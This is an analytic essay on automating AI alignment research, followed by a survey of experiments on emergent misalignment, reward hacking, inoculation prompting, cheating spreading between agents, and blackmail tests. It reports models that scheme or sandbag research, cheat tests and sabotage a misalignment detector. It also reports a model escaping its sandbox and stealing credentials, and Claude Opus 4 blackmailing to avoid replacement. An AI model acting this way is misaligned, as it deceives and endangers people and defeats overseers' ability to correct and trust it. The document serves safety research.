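The fullest defence of having AI do alignment research is *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an April 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic later that year. He argues that building a safe AI researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research safely. So even if people can't build an aligned superintelligence directly, they may be able to build a safe AI researcher first and then use its help. Critics deride the plan as getting AI to do "our alignment homework", but Carlsmith notes that hardly anyone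 makes this complaint about using AI for cancer research. He adds that the old idea of a seed AI that keeps its goals as it improves itself was already a kind of automated alignment research.

The logic is sound, but "no harder" could still mean "almost as hard". Some people think that making an AI researcher trustworthy already involves nearly all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence, in which case building the researcher first saves little work. Carlsmith doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring extra problems.

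In the strongest form of the proposal, a human-level AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor, which aligns the next one, and so on, rather than aligning a superintelligence directly. The risk still accumulates with each handover. If there are ten handovers, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. A 90 percent chance overall would require each handover to have about a 99 percent chance of being safe.

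Other assumptions give better results. If each generation's research halves the risk of the next handover, the chance of getting through all ten handovers is about 90 percent. If all ten depend on a single assumption that is 95 percent likely to be true, and nothing else can go wrong, the overall chance is also 95 percent. But people can't count on later generations to repair an early failure, because a misaligned AI has no reason to give its successor the goals that people wanted.

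### Which research people could check

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but only if they can evaluate the research, prevent the AI from scheming (or get good work out of it even if it schemes), and provide enough time, data, computing power and effort. He focuses mostly on evaluation, because even an AI that isn't scheming might flatter its reviewers' prejudices, cheat on its tests or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

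Evaluation is easiest in what he calls "number-go-up" work, where researchers only check whether a score improved. In ordinary science they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new data and mathematical checks keep correcting them, and people have a good record in fields like physics and biology. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often keep disagreeing. Research is conceptual in this sense because of how people check it, not how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count, because it made predictions that other physicists could test.

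Alignment research includes all of these. Lowering the rate at which a model cheats is number-go-up work. When researchers trained models on insecure code and found that they became misaligned in unrelated ways, they were doing ordinary science. Deciding whether many such results show that a new model is safe is largely conceptual work.

Carlsmith would automate the empirical research first and use an enormous amount of it to develop ways of checking conceptual research. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. They could also train an AI only on old data and have it forecast later events that have already happened.

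People can also judge research by judging the researcher. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. To judge an AI, people can study how its good work carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If they train it on the easiest physics problems and it also does well on harder ones, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. But this fails if the AI deliberately behaves better on problems it knows people can check.

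Scheming also raises the standard for evaluation. A schemer could plant errors that would be discovered only after they had done their damage, or withhold good ideas (sandbagging). Peer review has never had to cope with large numbers of scientists secretly trying to make their field fail. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AIs capable of doing research won't be schemers. Alignment research has a long-term aim, but an AI can run one experiment without sharing that aim. Some people answer that any AI capable of serious science will start to ask what it really wants and then turn against humanity. Carlsmith observes that this view makes strong predictions about how much science people can do with AIs that don't scheme, so its supporters should become less confident as such AIs do more science.

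He is somewhat reassured that companies need good evaluation for other purposes too. An AI that flatters its reviewers is also bad at designing products or running AI experiments, so companies have a financial reason to fix the problem. However, a company can recover from bad capability research much more easily than from a bad argument that an AI is safe.

Carlsmith's plan therefore depends on how much conceptual work people need to do, and when. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build the first AI alignment researcher without major conceptual advances, just as they could automate physics without first making discoveries in physics. But he assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require such advances.

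Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, sees a difficulty with this order, because automating empirical alignment research takes nearly the same abilities as automating capability research, so the two will probably arrive together. He counts the design of alignment measures as conceptual work, and says it is often the hardest part of what empirical researchers do now. AI agents may soon be very good at improving whatever score people give them, which makes choosing the right score more important. He thinks anyone who automated conceptual research well would have more or less solved the problem.

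Researchers at Anthropic have kept to the measurable part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they gave AI agents faults such as deception and flattery to fix, partly because these already have public benchmarks. The agents did well, but nearly everyone expected AI to be able to do this part, so their success is little evidence that AI could do the conceptual part.

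### Whether useful AI would already be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book's online supplement (*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*) that an AI able to solve alignment would come too late to help. They write that the solutions people discuss when they try to solve the problem directly tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence and how to craft it. Scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could develop that understanding would also be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive", and people would be very unlikely to recognise a correct solution or distinguish an honest one from a trap.

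Yudkowsky and Soares add that noticing a bad proposal doesn't enable anyone to get a good one. Developers could keep rejecting proposals until they found no flaws in one, but its flaws might just be too well hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect companies to ignore warnings. They imagine a young AI that says it will betray its makers when it is more capable. The company blames alarmist writing in the training data and trains the AI to stop saying such things.

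The danger of relying on an AI to solve alignment depends on whether it could do alignment research as well as the best people before it could escape human control. People will have a useful AI that they can still manage if the research requires much less ability than escaping does, but not if the two require about the same ability.

Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research. A rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself, since it would want its successors to share its goals. This suggests that the capability level needed for such research (R) is no higher than the level needed to escape (D), though the two could be equal.

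In the 2022 forum discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant complained that Yudkowsky had never really explained why AI would become dangerous before it became helpful, and suspected he assumed that an AI would begin to improve itself explosively before it was much good at other research. Another participant guessed that people would get at least five to ten years of useful alignment work from AIs that were superhuman but not deceptive.

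Later experience supports the optimists on the easier half of the question, which is whether AI can help with alignment research before anyone loses control of it. It clearly can, since Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's AI was writing almost all of his team's research code by January 2026. But Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about an AI that could solve alignment itself, which is harder than writing code for human researchers.

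Even if R is below D, AI may pass from R to D very quickly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, note that AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals in board games and protein structure prediction. Within a year, Go AIs went from never having beaten a human professional to never losing to the best ones.

Research is less like Go than this comparison implies, because it takes many skills. AIs acquire these skills at different times, so Leike expects the automated researcher to emerge from a series of small improvements. But uneven progress makes a human-level researcher less likely. By the time an AI's weakest research skill reaches the level of the best people, it may be far better than they are at programming or persuasion. Anyone who plans to use a human-level AI should therefore say which of its abilities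 will be at human level.

### How much help would be enough

Leike thinks that researchers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They only need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects them to be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. He argues that if people could eventually learn to align a superintelligence, an AI of equal ability could learn it too.

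Even an unlimited amount of research at the level of the best human researchers might not solve alignment. In that case, Carlsmith says, people would have to refrain from building superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers, for example by running simulations of human brains on computers. Automated research might still provide the evidence that persuades people to stop.

Help from a less capable AI may still be valuable. Leike concedes that research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing, may be hard to automate, but he thinks people could partly make up for an AI's poor taste with its speed. They could let it try many experiments that a good researcher wouldn't bother with, then have it replicate the interesting results several times. This works for experiments that are easy to repeat, but not for deciding what a result implies about a much more capable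 AI, because getting the same result again wouldn't answer that question.

People who think well of current models still doubt that they are ready to take over alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, said it was a close call whether he would prefer the extrapolated volition of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human, though he would probably pick Claude. He remained very worried about future models. In his March 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, Barak rejected the idea that current alignment is "good enough" for AIs to "take it from here". He noted that developers still haven't fully solved dishonesty and reward hacking, and also need to learn how to monitor and align systems made up of vast numbers of agents.

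### Whether checking is easier than inventing

Leike originally based his case on the idea that a good proposal is easier to recognise than to invent. He wondered what the best of 100, or of a million, alignment ideas from a future AI would look like. A participant in the 2022 discussion objected that searching for proposals that look good to people would also find proposals that fool them.

Another participant illustrated this with numbers. Suppose that 2^200 of all possible 10,000-bit texts are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that only 2^100 of those would work. Then a promising proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. Choosing the most promising ones doesn't help if reviewers can only judge appearances.

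The reply was that the same sum would apply to proposals by people, whatever their ability, and would imply that nearly all persuasive human research is wrong. Neither people nor AIs pick proposals at random, so the sum doesn't show how often their proposals work. An opponent answered that human researchers know how they reached their conclusions and can show others, whereas an AI's real reasoning may be quite different from the explanation it gives. If so, having grounds to trust the process that produced the proposals matters more than counting them, which is also the lesson of Carlsmith's detective.

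The participants also disagreed about cryptography. One guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher good. On this view, recognising a good answer is easy only after researchers have done most of the work in a field. An opponent argued that people still find it easier to recognise a good cipher, or a good attack on one, than to invent it. Both may be right, since recognising a good answer could be much easier than inventing one and still be too hard.

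Leike distinguished a strong version of the claim from a weak one. In the strong version, unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was probably false. In the weak version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them, and he was fairly optimistic about that. He was much more concerned about accepting bad proposals than rejecting good ones, because an AI can always produce more.

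Reviewers who judge 99 percent of an AI's alignment proposals correctly can still approve mostly unsound ones if sound proposals are rare. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and that reviewers approve 99 percent of sound proposals and 1 percent of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they approve about one that is sound and ten that aren't, so an approved proposal has only about a 9 percent chance of being sound. That chance stays the same however many proposals the AI writes. To raise it, people need better reviewers or an AI whose proposals are more often sound.

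The field's history gives some support to the pessimists. In an interview that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky observed that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, even though both are honest. He asked how people could then verify the results of "aliens who are possibly lying". This long dispute is good evidence about conceptual questions, which are mostly what he and Christiano argue about, but much weaker evidence about questions that an experiment can answer. The premise that checking is easier therefore holds best for experimental work, which Carlsmith wants to automate first.

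### How the plan could fail without scheming

Much of this dispute is about AIs that might deceive people. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argued in May 2026 that the plan could end in catastrophe even if no AI tried to sabotage it. They worry that people might be confident they had aligned the next AI and be wrong. They set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align it, because people would at least know that they had failed.

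In their model of the plan, Agent N and its human colleagues study Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The estimate also has to be calibrated. If the researchers say each of 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them should be scheming.

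Since researchers can't safely give a powerful AI a real chance to do enormous harm, they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, readings of the AI's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. How much this evidence reveals about the powerful AI is a fuzzy question, and people tend to judge such questions badly.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI on human approval, which tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for, for example naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being evaluated that it was in a test. AI can write far more papers than people have time to read carefully. Eventually its arguments may depend on concepts that no human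 can understand. And once AI designs its own alignment measures, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that tries to improve scores on it.

Some of this already happens in a milder form. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Cheating is easy to detect on these tasks because the people who set them know they are impossible. With a real research question, they wouldn't know whether an honest success was possible.

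Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by continuing to test their ideas. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and Einstein's theory counted against it. Their mistake delayed progress, but people who wrongly conclude that a superhuman AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

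### Evidence that fails together

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Suppose that three tests each miss 10 percent of misaligned models. If the tests fail independently, a misaligned model passes all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If they all miss the same models, the probability is 10 percent, a hundred times higher, and the two extra tests add no information.

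Researchers often won't know which case they are in. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that the tests are independent and a 10 percent chance that they all share one blind spot, the probability that a misaligned model passes all three is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, or about 1.1 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the possible blind spot. Running ten tests instead of three would lower the probability only to about 1 percent, so the researchers would do much better to look for a test that fails in a different way.

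Shared assumptions raised the chance that the chain of handovers would succeed, because every handover has to be safe. They had the opposite effect on testing, where only one test has to catch the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all conclude the next agent isn't scheming and all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, the ten papers may provide little more evidence than one. AIs doing research are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they may share weights and training data, and their human reviewers also have biases in common. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't fails at once. People could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, but if an AI chooses those papers, people have to trust its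 choice.

A reader of *Alignment is not solved* made a similar point to Leike in January. The reader argued that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, which copies of one model can't do. Leike agreed that this was a worry. For a period, he expected AI to do more and more of the research while people still checked the important results, so they could spot shared errors and instruct the AI to avoid them. That is a reasonable answer for errors that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that people can't recognise.

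Their paper makes a good case that such failures are possible, but it doesn't estimate how common they would be. The comparison with human research also depends on how developers train the AI. A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested training it to imitate existing alignment research instead of to win approval, which would do less to encourage convincing mistakes. Developers could also have differently trained models check one another, though models that learned from much of the same text would still miss some of the same errors. The argument is strongest against a developer that treats each of many reassuring AI-written papers as new evidence.

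It does not argue that alignment is out of reach. Geoffrey Irving, one of its four authors, debated Yudkowsky in August 2026, after leaving the institute to become chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

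### The proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that before developers rely on AI, they need to train it to do well at tasks that people judge badly. Developers can't just reward the answers that people like, since those are often wrong. They could instead train the AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over (generalisation), or find ways to help people judge the hard tasks (scalable oversight).

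As an example of generalisation, developers might train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn enough about models to design a better test. But it might learn only how models behave in the existing tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the training may not help, and the developers can't find out by checking the new test because they are bad at judging such tests. They would need a theory good enough to predict when a skill carries over, or an independent way to evaluate how well the AI designs tests.

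Good writing is hard to define, but people are fairly good at recognising it, so developers can train AI directly on human judgements of prose. That approach doesn't work where human judgements are unreliable, so AI's success at writing doesn't show that the alignment problem will solve itself.

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people evaluate AI. They might divide a hard question into smaller ones, or have two AIs debate so that a judge needs to settle only the point on which the answer depends. But some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, such as how much people can learn about a new model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned one. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how many debates they heard. Physicists might be equally unable to evaluate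 superhuman research. He thinks it should be much easier to evaluate research by AIs that are only as good as the best human researchers, which is all that the first step of his plan requires.

Combining the answers is harder still. Existing debate methods treat an argument as a chain of deductions, so if each step is valid, the conclusion follows. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates that depend on one another. As in the example of the three tests, people can judge every estimate correctly and still get the combined estimate wrong by a factor of a hundred.

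These doubts are about whether the methods are ready, and researchers can test how well the methods work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much a method helps non-experts answer questions that normally require an expert. One team could also tell an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could use AI to look for them. Carlsmith proposed very similar experiments a year earlier and differs mainly in emphasis. He expects automated empirical research to improve people's ability to check everything else, while Bowkis and colleagues stress that even seemingly clear-cut experiments contain judgements that may be wrong.

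### What "quickly" depends on

Even if an AI made alignment research ten times faster, it might not finish the work in time, because it might speed up capability research just as much. Leike acknowledged this in 2022, noting that much empirical alignment research is ordinary machine learning work, so AI might already be automating capability research by the time it contributed much to alignment.

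As a hypothetical example, suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace and a dangerously capable AI is three years away.

| Speed-up of alignment work | Speed-up of capability work | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI ready | Pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 0.3 years | 0.7 years |
| 4 times | 10 times | 2.5 years | 0.3 years | 2.2 years |
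| 10 times | None | 1 year | 3 years | None |

Speeding up alignment and capability work equally can't change which finishes first, but a tenfold speed-up of both would shorten the pause needed for alignment to catch up from seven years to about eight months. This may be the best argument for automated alignment research, since a developer or government that would never accept a seven-year pause might accept an eight-month one. But the benefit disappears if nobody pauses. If capability work went ten times faster, alignment work would then have to go more than 33 times faster to finish first.

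It is unclear whether AI will speed up alignment research or capability research more. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so they could gain more from cheap, fast labour. That advantage would shrink if researchers had to train large models from scratch to learn how scheming begins. Capability research also has clearer measures of success, which makes it easier to automate. The outcome also depends on how much of its AI's time a company chooses to spend on alignment. The last row of the table describes a company that uses its AI to speed up only alignment research, and whose rivals don't overtake it.

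Forecasters disagree about how much time is left. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. A later explosion would give people more time to test an automated researcher before they depend on it. Carlsmith thinks that doing alignment research frantically during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, so he regards restraint in building more capable AI as essential even if alignment research is successfully automated.

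Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, in a November interview. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

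Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company paused halfway through an intelligence explosion to let its AI work on alignment, a rival could steal the model and keep improving it without doing the alignment work. The company would then have to choose between resuming before that work was done and letting the rival get ahead.

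## Experiments on whether trained models keep the goals they were given

A company that hands its alignment research to an AI needs the AI's good behaviour to carry over from situations its developers could check to ones they couldn't. Since 2025 researchers have tested this by changing one part of a model's training and looking for changes in its behaviour elsewhere. They have found that bad behaviour spreads surprisingly far and that good behaviour also spreads, though most of the evidence on good behaviour comes from a company measuring its own models.

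### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model a little extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without any warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

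*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two comparison groups of models. One group learned from secure answers to the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither group became broadly misaligned on the original tests, so insecure code alone wasn't the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that slipping flawed code to someone who doesn't want it implies that the assistant is malicious, while giving it to someone who wants it implies nothing bad.

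In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models that had never had safety training were affected about as much, so the fine-tuning wasn't just removing the effects of safety training.

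Another model had written the bad answers on request, so the fine-tuned model might have been copying the malice in them. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever scores well. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model still became misaligned, even though a score carries far less information than a written answer.

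To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components people can try to interpret. One component responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did much the same with four openly available models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single component produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and they traced the components to web pages about villains and domination.

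The likely explanation is that a language model learns many kinds of character from human writing. Training it to give bad advice makes it more like a character who would give such advice, and that character has other vices too. This explanation fits better with Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that AI misbehaviour shows "human drives" than with the picture of a mind with random goals. The result is less reassuring about control, because the trainers chose one bad habit and the model also acquired others they hadn't chosen.

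If traits change together, repairing one should help repair others. Wang and colleagues found that training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and the same amount of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, reduced it to 0.5 percent. Causing misalignment also takes a fairly high share of bad data. Three quarters of the code examples had to be insecure to cause even mild misalignment, though a quarter was enough for health advice. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that of six small models trained on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat, only one became clearly misaligned, giving bad answers 18 percent of the time.

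### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether dilution and repair remove the problem or only hide it. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Twenty percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

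Insecure code had a larger effect. GPT-4o trained on data that was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time under the standard test, but 25 percent of the time when told to format its answers as a piece of Python text. Training on good conversation afterward reduced misalignment under this instruction much more than mixing other examples in with the insecure code. A model trained only on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the same instruction.

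These cues also cast some doubt on one of Betley's comparison groups, the models trained to write insecure code for teaching. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like a teacher's request for class materials, GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-4o models.

These researchers knew which cue to try because they had planted the bad data themselves, but a company that doesn't know what is wrong with its data wouldn't know to ask about fish. It could run thousands of tests, find no problems, and still learn very little. Testing a schemer that never slips up reveals little for the same reason, although here the model isn't trying to hide anything.

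### Misalignment that grows out of cheating

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, a cause of misalignment that arises in ordinary training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments.

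As the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. They had not trained it to do any of this. Further training on people's ratings made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. Dubiński and colleagues later found the same split between contexts.

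The most effective remedy was to change the instructions during training so that cheating was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but it showed far less of the other misbehaviour, whereas strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour worse. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions of both kinds. The most permissive says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this helps developers test their environments. The harshest says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so badly. Cheating under the harsh instruction trains the model to act like a dangerous AI, whereas cheating under the permissive one trains it to follow instructions. Betley's teaching examples seem to have worked in the same way.

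Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it five times under each condition, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that the model could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never discovered the cheats. Models trained on a version with the loopholes closed also stayed well behaved. This is good evidence that cheating, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misalignment. With inoculation, the cheating models scored about as well as those that had never cheated.

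Other teams have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main measure of misalignment. The effect occurs in at least some models, but nobody can yet predict its size.

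Inoculation also doesn't fully remove the unwanted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said it was Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the format of the training examples. Most of the inoculated models did so no more than 1 percent of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100 percent when the prompt included the instruction used in training. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made them say they were Hitler again. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation: the prompts that best revive the behaviour put the model into an internal state close to the one it was in during training. Developers might be able to use this similarity to search for dangerous prompts before releasing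 a model.

The inoculating instruction can be crude. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three settings by telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". But Anthropic researchers found that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that inoculating models before fine-tuning cut misalignment outside the subject of the training from 41 to 17 percent.

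In August 2026 Anthropic tried something closer to a real training run gone wrong. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's large Opus models on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building bioweapons when doing so would satisfy a grader.

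That comparison shows that training changed the model, but not which part of training did it. To separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the amount of reinforcement learning, Qi and colleagues would need a second model, trained from the same starting point for just as long, but in environments without loopholes. Jose and Stastny had such a model on a smaller scale.

Hacker-Opus's misalignment was also narrower than the 2025 model's. It appeared aligned whenever there was no grader to please, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task at hand. But they say it is very hard to tell from ordinary alignment tests that anything is wrong with it.

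### Whether more capable models cheat more

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, found no consistent relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat. The coding company Cursor reported that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that no honest program can pass, found the same general trend, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, another test, found that more capable models cheat less. The way a company trains its models probably matters more than how capable they are. This is roughly what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that greater intelligence doesn't by itself bring good goals.

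Rogero also reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model cheated in 80 percent of attempts both under the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. The differences may be due to chance, but asking the model not to cheat clearly didn't work. Language models understand such requests, so this is a small example of how a model can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it.

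### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that varied only what AI agents saw of their teammates' work. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Fourteen of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

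Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. In some conditions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These are results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments:

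| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

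Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Agents shown only the statement about acceptance cheated in 30 of 68 cases, against 4 of 68 for agents with an empty record and no such statement. Some of this cheating may come from confusion between two instructions, since an agent could take the statement as a hint about what the people running the task wanted. Vaid also considers a simpler explanation, that agents learn a method from the record, because honest programs always failed and the recorded code passed. Both explanations are probably partly right, because the label made a large difference but many agents also copied rejected cheats.

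Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over the following rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than those in the table, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and did not control which other agents cheated.

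Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning their teams early. When an agent warned its team about the faulty test before a cheat had been labelled in the record, 20 percent of the others cheated. When the same warning came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted, 82 percent cheated. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

It is less clear that the agents' goals changed. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. This looks more like going along with the group than a lasting preference for cheating. A company running thousands of agents at once would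 still have a problem, but it could address much of it by controlling what the agents see.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model and notes that Hu and colleagues had found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This evidence is too weak to credit Anthropic's methods, but it shows that models don't inevitably copy the cheats they see.

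### Good behaviour that carries over

The best evidence for optimism began with a failure in Anthropic's tests. The company had models act as a company email agent that discovers it is about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), on the company's research blog, reports several remedies tried on Claude Sonnet 4. The model finished its basic training before the blackmail test became public, so it couldn't have read about the test. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. The first remedy, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When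 the examples also had the AI explain its ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 percent.

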